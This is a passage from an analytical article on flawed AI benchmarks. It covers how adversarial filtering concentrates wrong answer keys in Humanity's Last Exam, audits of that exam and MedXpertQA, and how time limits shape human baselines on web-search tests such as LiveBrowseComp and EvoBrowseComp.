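| 80% | 1,900 | 485 | 20% |
| 95% | 475 | 485 | 51% |

In general, let f be the faulty share of the submissions, s the chance that the model solves a sound question and m the chance that it matches a wrong key. The faulty share after filtering is

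f′ = f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + (1 − f)(1 − s)]

If a question is kept only when every model on a panel fails it, s is the chance that at least one model solves the question, and m is the chance that at least one matches a wrong key. As s approaches 100%, f′ does too, unless the models also come to match the wrong keys.

The exam's numbers are compatible with an ordinary error rate among the questions first submitted. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed the model check. If 15.4% of those had wrong answer keys, that would be about 2,000 questions, or 3% of all attempts, close to the 3.3% average that Northcutt and colleagues found across ten older benchmarks. This estimate is rough because reviewers later rejected most of the 13,000, presumably including some with wrong keys, and because a disputed key isn't always wrong.

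Ambiguous questions don't pass the filter as easily. If a question has two defensible answers and models choose between them at random, four independent models will all miss the answer key only about 6% of the time. Most of the ambiguous questions that remain will be ones where the models agree on a reading the writer didn't intend.

### FutureHouse's check against published research

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published the first large outside audit in July 2025. It covered the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its own agent, Crow, together with independent specialists. They concluded that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers (more exactly, 29%, with a margin of 3.7 points) and supported about 50%. The other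 20% depended on interpretation.

One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which laboratories have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, that chemists dispute whether it is "noble" at all, and that it is missing from published tables of the Earth's noble gases.

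Another question asks what researchers have recorded adult snakeflies eating, and the answer key gives nectar. FutureHouse found reports of related insects feeding on nectar but none of snakeflies doing so. This is weaker evidence of an error, because the question writer's explanation mentions several papers that do record it, which FutureHouse may have missed.

The 29% is therefore an estimate of how often published evidence seems to conflict with the key. This could differ from how often the key is wrong, because a paper can be mistaken and the exam accepted questions based on unpublished research. The specialists also saw the writer's explanation when they judged each key, so their verdicts don't show how often an expert would reach the same answer independently. The result covers only about an eighth of the exam and does not cover mathematics, its largest subject.

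FutureHouse blamed the errors on how the organisers had collected questions. Writers had to produce questions that the models got wrong, and reviewers could leave a solution unverified if checking it would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse thought this encouraged trick questions that confused even their writers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

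### The organisers' own audits

Phan and colleagues had already audited the exam in two main rounds, each with a new sample of 300 questions. They recruited students from leading US universities to solve the questions in full. When a student disagreed with the listed answer, the question's writer could defend it.

After the first round, the organisers looked for features the disputed questions shared. Some were too open-ended, some depended on how the writer had rounded a number, and some came from writers whose submissions the organisers had often rejected. The organisers removed or revised similar questions throughout the exam before the second round. They finally estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions. With a sample of 300, this estimate could be off by about four percentage points in either direction by chance.

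In response to FutureHouse, the organisers reviewed another set of biology, chemistry and health questions, this time with several experts per question. They found disagreement on about 18%. Counting a question as disputed whenever a single expert dissented would have raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%, so the counting rule may explain much of the gap between the two audits.

Phan and colleagues defend the stricter rule with cases in which one reviewer knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. If the dissenters change their minds after seeing such a paper, the key was probably right, and 18% is the better estimate of how many keys are wrong. The 25% is more useful for predicting how often a competent specialist working alone would reject a key. Letting writers reply also has a drawback, because the questions they were defending had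 earned them co-authorship and sometimes a prize.

Their other two explanations are less reassuring. They say that some answers come from a contributor's own experiments, which outsiders can't easily verify, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. But the submission rules required "specific, unambiguous answers accepted by domain experts". If other experts can't confirm an answer, a model's score on that question partly measures whether it agrees with one researcher. Asking for the most plausible option can be fair if the wording makes that clear.

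### HLE-Verified: checking and repairing the whole exam

A team from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They confirmed 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

In the first of two stages, outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its explanation separately. Several models also tried each question eight times, and a program compared their answers with the key. Internal experts then decided whether to confirm the question. In the second stage, two teams of specialists independently proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, models proposed more, and internal experts chose among the proposals or combined them.

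Some errors were clear. The answer key for one question gave the wrong part of the brain as the site of damage that completely paralyzes the nerve controlling most eye movement. The corrected answer is the midbrain, which contains that nerve's nucleus.

The 1,832 unconfirmed questions are not necessarily all faulty. Many of the 689 uncertain questions needed expertise that the team didn't have, and the team attempted repairs in only five fields. Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores.

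Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after revision to measure the effect on scores. They also reported results separately for the questions whose wording or answer they had changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
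| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

They report average gains of 7 to 10 points on the whole exam and 30 to 40 on the changed questions. Comparing the two gains gives an estimate of how much of the exam they changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and just under 10 overall, so the changed questions make up about 26% of the text-only exam if nothing else affected its score. The other models' gains give estimates between 24% and 29%.

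This is well above the organisers' 15.4%, but the two figures measure different things. Zhai and colleagues counted faulty notation as a defect, and in computer science it accounted for 95% of the problems they found in question wording. Most of the problems they found in answers, however, were plain errors, including about 70% of those in chemistry and 97% of those in biology and medicine.

The repairs also made the models look less overconfident. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 points to 28. Some of the apparent overconfidence may have been justified confidence in correct answers that were marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

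### Could the repairs favour the models?

Models helped decide the repaired answers. In the second stage, a model received the question, its answer key and earlier models' answers, and proposed a correction. A model then chose among three candidate repairs or rejected them all, and a model also audited the result. Zhai and colleagues say that these outputs were only supporting evidence and that experts made the decisions. They don't name the models or report how often the experts overruled them.

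If a question has two defensible answers and the experts adopt the one that models tend to give, scores rise even though no model has improved. One of the published repairs may be such a case. The question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what share of the pieces the second model should accept if the same model does both jobs. The writer answered "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. But an engineer running the test on real hardware could well measure slightly less than 1, and the writer may have been asking about that measured result.

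The scores show no sign of an advantage for Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It gained 34.3 points on the changed questions, and the other six models gained 34.4 on average. This comparison isn't conclusive, partly because Qwen's two original scores are identical to those of Claude Opus 4.5, which could be a copying error. It also can't detect an advantage that all the models share.

The repaired questions do look easier for models. Based on the 26% estimate, Grok 4.1 scored about 24% on the unchanged questions and 43% on the repaired ones. GPT-5.2 scored about 40% and 52%. Only Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both.

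Repairs biased towards the models' answers would produce this pattern, but so would the original filter, which let through even easy questions if their keys were wrong. With a corrected key, for example, every model would get the earlier octahedron question right. To separate the two explanations, experts would have to answer a sample of the repaired questions without seeing the key or any model's answer.

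Even some of the 668 confirmed questions may be open to dispute. *Theoria* (2026) tested a system for verifying models' reasoning on 185 of them. The system certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the key. According to the paper, the other nine were also defensible and differed from the key in convention, interpretation or the way a program had extracted the answer. These nine cases are only weak evidence, because the people who built the system benefit from judging them defensible.

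### Physics: auditing the questions that a model failed

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher fault rate in physics. The team, mostly from Yale University, gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions. The model failed every attempt on 98 of them. Doctoral students in physics then examined these failures and attributed 86 to the question or its answer key, four to the automatic grader and eight to the model.

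One of the wrong keys is impossible at a glance. The question concerns the angles between stars as two observers see them, and asks for the value of

(1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄)

The answer key is −√2, but a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator of this fraction can be negative. The question writer derived the right expression but then made an arithmetic mistake, and the correct answer is 2 − √2. A reviewer could have spotted the problem in well under five minutes.

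If the students were right, at least 43% of the text-only physics questions are faulty. The share could be higher, because nobody checked the questions that the model had answered "correctly". But the students saw an AI-written preliminary review along with each question, and they disagreed on 24 of the 84 questions that two of them reviewed. A third review settled these. In 13 of the 24, one student blamed the question and the other blamed the model. Even if all 13 were the model's fault, at least 73 of the 202 questions, or 36%, would still be faulty.

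Ansari and colleagues also defined faults more broadly than the organisers did in their audits, counting missing assumptions as well as wrong answers. They didn't give the question writers a chance to reply.

After the team dropped the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The increase is not evidence that the questions were faulty, because removing any 86 questions that a model got wrong from a set of 202 would raise a score of 47.3% to 82%. The case for the higher score depends entirely on the students' verdicts on those questions.

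Choosing what to audit by one model's failures can also favour that model. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored 47.3% and 47.0% before the audit, and 78.7% and 75.7% after it. A three-point lead on 116 questions could be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect when only one model's failures can be challenged. Li measured the opposite effect, a penalty for a model whose vote removed questions it had answered correctly.

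### How much of the error rate comes from the filter?

PubHealthBench, which Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) present in *Healthy LLMs?*, gives some idea of how often faults occur without adversarial filtering. A language model wrote more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions from UK government guidance on public health, and a program removed questions that seemed inconsistent with the source text. The team did not filter out questions that models could answer. People then reviewed a random sample of 800 questions, and the team estimated that 5.5% of the benchmark was ambiguous or invalid (95% interval 4.1% to 7.3%).

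Filtering explains at most part of the gap between 5.5% and the rates for Humanity's Last Exam. Anyone can check a PubHealthBench answer against the passage it came from, whereas some of the exam's answers take hours of specialist work to verify. Questions at the edge of a field are more likely to have wrong answer keys, even before filtering.

The PubHealthBench results show how much filtering could raise the share of invalid questions. Most of the benchmark's invalid questions have a second option that is as good as the official answer, so models matched the key on about 60% of them. If a builder filtered the benchmark with a model that answers 90% of the sound questions correctly, roughly what the best models managed, the invalid share would rise from 5.5% to about 19% by the formula above, even with no new errors added.

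Ansari and colleagues made a closer comparison within physics by using the same review process on 100 random questions from UGPhysics, which draws on existing undergraduate exercises. They found faults in 18, compared with 86 of 202 from the exam. For a question to be included in the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol had to fail all five attempts if it came from the exam, but only one attempt if it came from UGPhysics. The exam's questions are also more advanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of more advanced material.

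*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that wrong answer keys also occur among research-level questions that nobody filtered against AI models. Specialists in theoretical physics contributed 50 unpublished problems, the hardest they could supply. A typical one would take a leading expert up to a day. The team kept problems even if AI could solve them, because it wanted a representative set.

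GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to fail several problems. The team consulted the specialists who had written them, and the specialists found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Judged against the corrected solutions, GPT-6 Astra's answers to these problems were all right, and its score with web search was 49 out of 50.

The one remaining failure was a problem no model solved. It asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and its intended solution stretches the meaning of the question's wording. If the team had filtered the set against GPT-6 Astra using the original keys, every question left except this one would have had a wrong key from the specialists.

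The experts rechecked an answer when a model disagreed with it but not when the model agreed, so a wrong answer in the key could have gone unnoticed if GPT-6 Astra gave the same one. Such a match is unlikely to have happened by chance, because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. It could have happened if an expert relied on AI to solve a problem, as some did, and that AI made the same mistake as GPT-6 Astra.

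### The highest score a perfect model could expect

A model that answers every sound question correctly will still lose points on faulty ones. If f is the faulty share of the test and m is the chance that such a model matches a faulty key, its expected score is

C = 1 − f(1 − m)

Estimates so far give very different ceilings, meaning the score a perfect model would get. The ceilings in the table are calculated as if every disputed answer key were wrong and, for the exam, mostly as if a perfect model would never give the same answer as a disputed key.

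| Questions | Whose estimate | Faulty share | Faulty keys matched | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubHealthBench | Harris and colleagues | 5.5% | about half | 97% |
| Exam, all subjects | Phan and colleagues | 15.4% | none | 85% |
| Exam, text-only | Zhai and colleagues | about 26% | 20% | 79% |
| Exam, chemistry and biology | FutureHouse | 29% | none | 71% |
| Exam, physics | Ansari and colleagues | 43% | none | 57% |

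The 26% comes from the score gains in *HLE-Verified*. The 20% next to it is the highest share of the changed questions on which any model's answer matched the original key. The only fault in some of those questions was their notation.

Faulty questions also make improvements look smaller. With a ceiling of 85%, a model that solves ten percentage points more of the sound questions gains only 8.5 points on the exam. The model with the top score on the organisers' leaderboard, 54.8%, would have solved about 65% of the sound questions if it matched none of the disputed answer keys.

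In physics, GPT-5.6 Sol's original score of 47.3% was already within ten points of the ceiling. A model could exceed the ceiling by making the same mistakes as the question writers or by memorising the published answer keys. A score well above the ceiling would suggest either that the audits had overestimated the faults or that the model had seen the answers.

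## Selecting questions that both models and people get wrong: MedXpertQA

The filter for Humanity's Last Exam used only models. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), mostly at Tsinghua University, used both models and people's answers to filter questions for *MedXpertQA*, a set of 4,460 multiple-choice questions from medical examinations. They had records of how people had answered the original questions, and mainly kept those that many had got wrong. ARC-AGI-3 did the opposite, keeping a game only if people could finish it.

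The questions come from two US licensing exams for doctors, the board exams of 17 medical specialties, and collections with many images, such as a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The benchmark has a text part with ten options per question and an image part with five.

| Stage | Text | Images | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question bank | 26,675 | 10,868 | 37,543 |
| After the filter on people's answers | 5,013 | 5,133 | 10,146 |
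| After the model filter | 2,612 | 2,125 | 4,737 |
| After removing near-duplicates | 2,578 | 2,105 | 4,683 |
| After expert review | 2,455 | 2,005 | 4,460 |

The counts put the human filter first, although Zuo and colleagues describe the model filter as the first step.

### Fourteen attempts by five models

The filter used eight models, but each question seems to have gone to only five of them. Three were small "basic" models, which each answered the question four times. One set of three handled text questions and another handled questions with images. The two "advanced" models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, apparently answered each question once, which gives the 14 attempts per question that Zuo and colleagues report.

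MedXpertQA dropped a question as too easy if any basic model answered it correctly all four times. Lucky guessing would rarely eliminate a question this way, since a model guessing among five options gets all four right about once in 600 tries. MedXpertQA kept the questions that every model answered incorrectly.

These rules leave unclear what happened to questions that some models got right some of the time. If Zuo and colleagues dropped those too, the filter was very strict, because 14 independent guesses among five options would all be wrong only 4% of the time. Yet 47% of the questions passed, so either the models kept choosing the same wrong options or some of these questions were kept.

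### The Brier score

To measure how hard a question had been for people, Zuo and colleagues used the *Brier score*, a standard measure of how accurate a forecast is. It treats the percentages of people who chose each option as a forecast of the right answer. For a question with N options,

B = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

where ŷᵢ is the share of people who chose option i, and yᵢ is 1 for the option in the answer key and 0 for the others. The score is zero if everyone agrees with the key, and a higher score means a harder question.

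Here are two invented questions that 40% of people answer correctly.

| Question | Chose the key | Chose each wrong option | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.12 |
| B | 40% | 60%, 0%, 0% | 0.18 |

For question B, the score is (0.6² + 0.6²) / 4 = 0.18. The same share of people answered A and B correctly, but the wrong answers to A look like scattered guesses, while most people chose the same wrong option on B. The Brier score can also rank questions in the opposite order from accuracy. A question where 34% of people chose the correct option and 22% chose each wrong one would score 0.145, so it would count as easier than B even though fewer people got it right.

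An option marked wrong may be popular because it misleads people with incomplete knowledge, or because it is correct and the key is wrong. On the earlier octahedron question, everyone gave the same answer, which differed from the key. With four options, that pattern would produce a Brier score of 0.5, the highest possible. Among questions with equal accuracy, selecting for high Brier scores therefore favors those that look most like they have a wrong key.

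### Thresholds by difficulty level

The Brier score a question needed to be selected depended on how difficult medical experts had rated it. Zuo and colleagues sorted the ratings into three levels and set a threshold for each, from the 3rd percentile of all Brier scores for the lowest level to the 25th for the highest.

MedXpertQA doesn't say which end the percentiles count from, but the numbers of questions suggest the hard end. If the filter had removed only the easiest 3% to 25%, at least three quarters of the bank would have stayed, but only 27% did. On this reading, a question that experts rated hard stayed if its Brier score was among the highest 25%, while one they rated easy had to be among the highest 3%.

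If experts consider a question easy but most people miss it, its answer key may well be wrong. The stricter threshold lets in few of these questions, but those few are the most extreme cases.

About 16.8% of the questions lacked the necessary human data and did not go through this filter. That is about 6,300 questions if the percentage refers to the whole bank. Most of them probably lacked only the expert rating, since fewer than 200 questions in the final set have no recorded answers from people.

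### Scores at release and now

GPT-5's score in the table comes from *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Sol's comes from *Sage-Med* (2026). The other scores are from the release.

| | Text | Images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 10% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the filter) | 21.3% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o (earlier version used in the filter) | 30.4% | 42.8% |
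| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.8% | – |
| People | 42.6% | 45.5% |
| o1 | 44.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 72% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 61.3% | 88.2% |

At release, o1 scored about two points higher than people on the text part. Zuo and colleagues tested it on only a tenth of the questions because of the cost, so that lead could easily be due to chance. The newer models clearly score higher than people on both parts. The benchmark's leaderboard (MedXpertQA, 2025) is a poor guide to this progress because it still ranked o1 first in November 2025.

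The human baseline comes from senior medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams, though Zuo and colleagues call it "Expert (Pre-Licensed)" and Yang and colleagues list it under "Clinicians". Some of the questions come from exams for specialists, and a student's failure on a cardiology question doesn't show that a cardiologist would find it hard. Zuo and colleagues also don't describe the test conditions, such as whether people had a time limit or could look things up.

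People also answered the original questions, before language models reworded them and increased the number of options per question to ten in the text part. Zuo and colleagues expect that these changes had little effect on human accuracy because the clinical content is the same. They didn't test this, and several new wrong options would probably mislead at least some people.

Some of the models' progress may come from memorisation. The data company Mercor compared five models from 2026 on the original image questions and on 200 held-out questions of its own in the same style. The models scored between 74% and 84% on the originals and between 61% and 65% on the new ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest on the originals but third on the new questions, where the scores are too close to rank the models reliably. The new questions may also be harder, so memorisation may not explain all of the average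 16-point drop.

### How selection lowers the human score

The human baseline comes from the same recorded answers that Zuo and colleagues used to select questions. Suppose a bank has 100 questions, and people average 80% on 50 of them, 60% on 30, and 40% on the other 20, for an overall score of 66%. If a builder keeps only the last 20 questions, the human score falls to 40%, even though the people and their answers are the same.

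The low score still reflects how hard the chosen questions are for students. Many of them have at least 500 recorded answers, so luck had little influence on which ones looked hard, and another group of similar students would probably score about as badly. But the score doesn't show how well students do on medical exams in general. That would require human accuracy on the whole question bank, which Zuo and colleagues don't report.

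Selection also makes it hard to compare people with models, because the builders used different rules to lower each score. With a stricter Brier threshold, the human score would have been lower and o1's lead probably larger. With no human filter, people might have outscored o1. Whether a model beats the human baseline on this benchmark therefore depends partly on where the builders set their thresholds.

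Selecting questions that people get wrong also removes a possible check on the answer keys, because the filter tends to discard questions on which most people agreed with the key. Both models and people can get a question wrong because its wording is misleading, or because it is sound but requires rare knowledge, and the two filters don't distinguish between these cases.

The discrimination check from educational testing could help separate them, but it needs each person's results across many questions. Zuo and colleagues describe only the overall percentage of people who chose each option, which doesn't show who chose the keyed answer.

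### What the expert review fixed

Zuo and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reword the questions, which made memorised answers less useful, and to write new wrong options for the text part. Licensed physicians then reviewed every question, comparing the new version with the original and checking that it was accurate, clear and answerable.

In the text part, the physicians found 399 questions with options that did not fit the question. Across both parts, they found 290 with inconsistent information and smaller numbers with formatting errors or an implausible story. If no question appears in two categories, they flagged 968 of 4,683 questions, or 21%. They corrected most of these and deleted 223 questions.

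Most of this work seems to have fixed problems introduced by the rewriting. The published list has no category for wrong answer keys. The guidelines did instruct reviewers to mark an original question invalid if it contained factual errors or could not be answered, so some of the 223 deletions may have been for this reason. But they don't instruct reviewers to answer a question without seeing the key.

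Some questions that passed the review still look doubtful. One example in the paper asks which of a patient's current medicines is causing a problem, but four of the ten options are drugs the patient doesn't take, so a careful reader can discard them without any medical knowledge. The model rejected the drug in the key because the drug rarely has that effect and only at high doses. Zuo and colleagues reply that the effect is well documented in patients with diabetes. In another example, they agree that both the key and the model's answer are changes that come with ageing, but consider the key a better explanation of the patient's symptoms. They may be right about the key in both examples.

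### How many keys might be wrong?

Two studies of other medical questions give a rough idea of the risk. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 3,076 questions from four established medical benchmarks. They flagged an answer key if all twelve models disagreed with it and at least eight chose the same alternative. Their audit ended with 59 flagged keys, about 2% of the total, though the models may share a misconception on some of these.

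At the same rate, MedXpertQA's question bank would contain about 750 questions with doubtful answer keys. Both filters tend to keep such questions, for the same reason that filtering concentrated wrong keys in Humanity's Last Exam. If all 750 passed both filters, they would make up 16% of the questions that reached the physicians.

In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians examined 319 questions from MedQA, a collection of licensing-exam questions. GPT-4's answers disagreed with the key on 80% of them. On 97 questions, or 30%, neither of two clinicians arrived at the answer in the key. Those 97 keys aren't necessarily all wrong, because the clinicians were judging GPT-4's arguments, which may have misled them, and some of the questions may just have been hard.

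The scores on MedXpertQA itself are more reassuring. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.8% on the text part, while DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training, scored 24.2%. Reasoning wouldn't help this much if most of the questions were faulty. On the image part, GPT-6.2 Sol's answers now match the key on 88.2% of questions, although memorised answers could make the keys look more accurate than they are. On the text part, its answers still differ from the key on 39% of questions, and some of those questions may be faulty.

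The recorded answers could help find the faulty questions. An audit could start with questions where people chose one option marked wrong more often than the keyed answer, and where strong models now choose that same option. Physicians could then answer those questions without seeing the key.

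## Time limits and permission to give up: LiveBrowseComp and EvoBrowseComp

On tests of web searching, where one question can take an afternoon, the time allowed can decide the human score.

Many of these tests follow BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The writers start with an answer and work backwards to a question. In one question of the same style, the solver must name a film whose director is also its only performer. One of its two production companies is named after a budgeting method of the 1970s, and the other has a five-letter name. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film from 2026. Finding the title from these clues may take hours, though a few web pages are enough to confirm it.

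The film question comes from *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which was designed to have questions that models couldn't answer from memory. People wrote its 335 questions, and each depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had the same aim but used AI agents to write 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. The agents based every answer on information from 2026.

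### How people were tested

For LiveBrowseComp, annotators who hadn't written any of the questions tried both the old BrowseComp questions and the new ones. They could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. The paper doesn't give the number of annotators or questions. It describes the solving times as closely matched between the two sets but shows them only in a chart.

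Wang and colleagues instead set a maximum of two hours per question. Six evaluators with a master's degree or doctorate, all fluent in English and Chinese, each worked on 100 questions. They could use a web browser but no AI assistant. They solved 24% of the English questions and 20% of the Chinese ones. Wang and colleagues recorded the remaining 78% of all questions as "gave up after 2h", although the evaluators had just run out of time.

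Two smaller studies used shorter times. Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026), in *HyperBrowseComp*, gave 30 questions to native speakers of Indonesian, Thai or Vietnamese, who could give up after an hour. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *K-BrowseComp*, gave four native Korean speakers up to 30 minutes for each of 60 questions.

| Benchmark | Time rule | Human attempts | Solved by people | Solved by a model |
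| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBrowseComp | at least 2 hours before giving up | not stated | 31% | 43% (GPT-5.4) |
| EvoBrowseComp | at most 2 hours | 600 | 22% | 42% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| HyperBrowseComp | at least 1 hour before giving up | 30 | 50% | 43% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| K-BrowseComp | at most 30 minutes | 60 | 15% | 43% (GPT-5.5) |

In the last two rows, the model answered the same questions as the people. In the first two, the model's score covers the whole benchmark.

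### Minimum and maximum times measure different things

A maximum time limit makes the score partly a measure of speed. With a two-hour limit, a question that takes a good searcher three hours counts as unsolved, just like a question nobody could answer.

A minimum time stops people from quitting early, so they have spent substantial time on any question they leave unsolved. But they may continue past the minimum, and the score depends on how long they choose to keep working. LiveBrowseComp's 31% may include answers found after three or four hours, while EvoBrowseComp's 22% can't, so the nine-point difference doesn't show that EvoBrowseComp is harder.

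In HyperBrowseComp, the median attempt lasted 54.6 minutes, but a few very long attempts raised the average to 89.5. At least half of the Thai attempts ran for more than an hour, so a one-hour limit would have ended them early.

Neither rule guarantees effort. An annotation company paid the LiveBrowseComp annotators about $9.60 an hour, which gave them little reason either to rush or to search hard. The EvoBrowseComp evaluators had an exhausting job. Each failed on an average of 78 questions, which at two hours per failure is 156 hours of unsuccessful searching, or about four working weeks.

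The rules also differ in how they treat a wrong answer. An EvoBrowseComp evaluator who submitted one kept working until the time limit, so people could try several answers, while the models could give only one. K-BrowseComp allowed people a single answer and reported wrong answers separately from timeouts. In 44 of its 51 failures, the person reached the half-hour limit without submitting an answer, and the other seven were wrong answers.

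### An unsolved question may still be solvable

When a person runs out of time, we learn only that this person didn't find the answer within the limit. Someone else might have found it, or the same person might have needed ten more minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a similar problem with people who were paid to spend up to eight hours on a programming task. Many failures seemed to have causes that don't apply to models. Some people lacked the expertise for the task, and others stopped for unclear reasons, possibly boredom or an interruption.

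K-BrowseComp provides direct evidence that people can fail on solvable questions. People solved only one of the 30 human-written questions in the sample, while GPT-5.5 solved 15 of them. At least 14 of the questions people failed therefore had answers that a searcher could find. Lee and colleagues also checked every answer against public web pages, and they warn that low human accuracy doesn't mean the answers can't be verified.

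Some unsolved questions may nevertheless be faulty. Wang and colleagues checked 400 EvoBrowseComp questions against the evidence their AI writer had collected, and 87.8% passed every check. If all the others are impossible to answer, they account for about 12 percentage points of the 78% of questions that people failed to solve. However, the reviewers could see the evidence and the answer, so they may have missed ambiguities that someone searching without them would notice.

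Both projects used models to look for questions with more than one answer. For LiveBrowseComp, four models each searched for an answer eight times, and reviewers checked whether any alternative they proposed also fitted all the clues. Wang and colleagues used six models with three attempts each, and discarded a question if more than 80% of the 18 answers were the same "wrong" one. That rule would remove the earlier octahedron question, which an ordinary adversarial filter keeps.

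### Drawing the share solved against time

Plotting the share of questions solved against time shows how the score depends on the time limit, which a single percentage does not. The plot requires only a record of when each attempt ended and whether it succeeded.

Suppose ten people each work on a different question. Six finish after 40, 70, 100, 130, 150 and 210 minutes, and the other four are still searching after four hours. A model solves four of the ten questions.

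| Limit | People | Model | Who leads? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 10% | 40% | the model, by 30 points |
| 2 hours | 30% | 40% | the model, by 10 points |
| 4 hours | 60% | 40% | people, by 20 points |

Doubling the limit from two hours to four doubles the human score and reverses the comparison with the model, even though the people, the questions and the model's answers are the same. With a fixed limit, the curve's height at each time is the number of questions solved so far divided by the total number of attempts. The curve ends at the limit, and the data don't show whether it would have kept rising.

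A minimum makes this harder, because people stop at different times. Suppose three of the seven people still searching after two hours give up right away, and one of the remaining four succeeds at 130 minutes. Simple counting gives four out of ten, or 40%, but that treats the three who left as if they had searched until 130 minutes and failed.

The standard solution comes from survival analysis, the study of how long it takes until something happens. An attempt that stops early is *right-censored*, meaning we know only that solving takes longer than the time spent. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robots, treats a run that times out as right-censored, and an unrecoverable failure, such as losing an item outside the workspace, as never finishing. A search test could also treat a final wrong answer as never finishing.

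To draw the curve, let nᵢ be the number of people still searching just before time tᵢ, and dᵢ the number who solve their question at that time. The share still unsolved at time t is then

U(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

where the product runs over all solving times up to t. In the example, 70% of the questions are unsolved after 100 minutes. At 130 minutes one of the four remaining searchers succeeds, which gives 0.70 × 3/4 = 52.5% unsolved, or 47.5% solved. This assumes that the people who left had the same chance of success as those who stayed. People tend to leave when they are stuck, so the true figure is probably between 40% and 47.5%.

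One curve for a whole benchmark needs only one attempt per question, but a separate curve for each question would need many people to attempt it, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes as impractical for its own tasks.

### What four hours might have changed

EvoBrowseComp's published results give only one point on its curve, 22% after two hours. A rough extension is possible with the simplest model in survival analysis, which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes as a constant hazard rate. Here it would mean that an unsolved question always has the same chance of being solved in the next minute. If 78% of questions remain after two hours, 78% of those would remain after two more:

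1 − 0.78² = 39% solved

People usually solve the easier questions first and then slow down, so they would probably score between 22% and 39% after four hours. Their score could be higher if most searches take a long time to produce anything. Averaged over both languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 42% and would probably stay ahead. Kimi K2.6 scored 25% and GLM-5 scored 35%, so people might overtake both.

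Limits affect models too. Wang and colleagues allowed each model 40 tool calls per question, each a search or a page visit. At its maximum reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded this limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%, below the human evaluators' 24%. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%. Whether this model outscores the evaluators therefore depends on its reasoning setting, which affects how quickly it uses up its tool calls.

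In *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents write data for improving other models, one agent's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when its time limit increased from 45 minutes to 180. The order of the three groups of tasks by score also changed, so the results under the short limit gave a misleading picture of which tasks suited the agent best.

### Using human solve rates to match two tests

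LiveBrowseComp tests whether models find answers by searching or mainly use the web to confirm what they already know. The average score of 11 models with search fell from about 64% on BrowseComp to 36% on LiveBrowseComp, and individual models dropped between 13.8 and 35.8 points.

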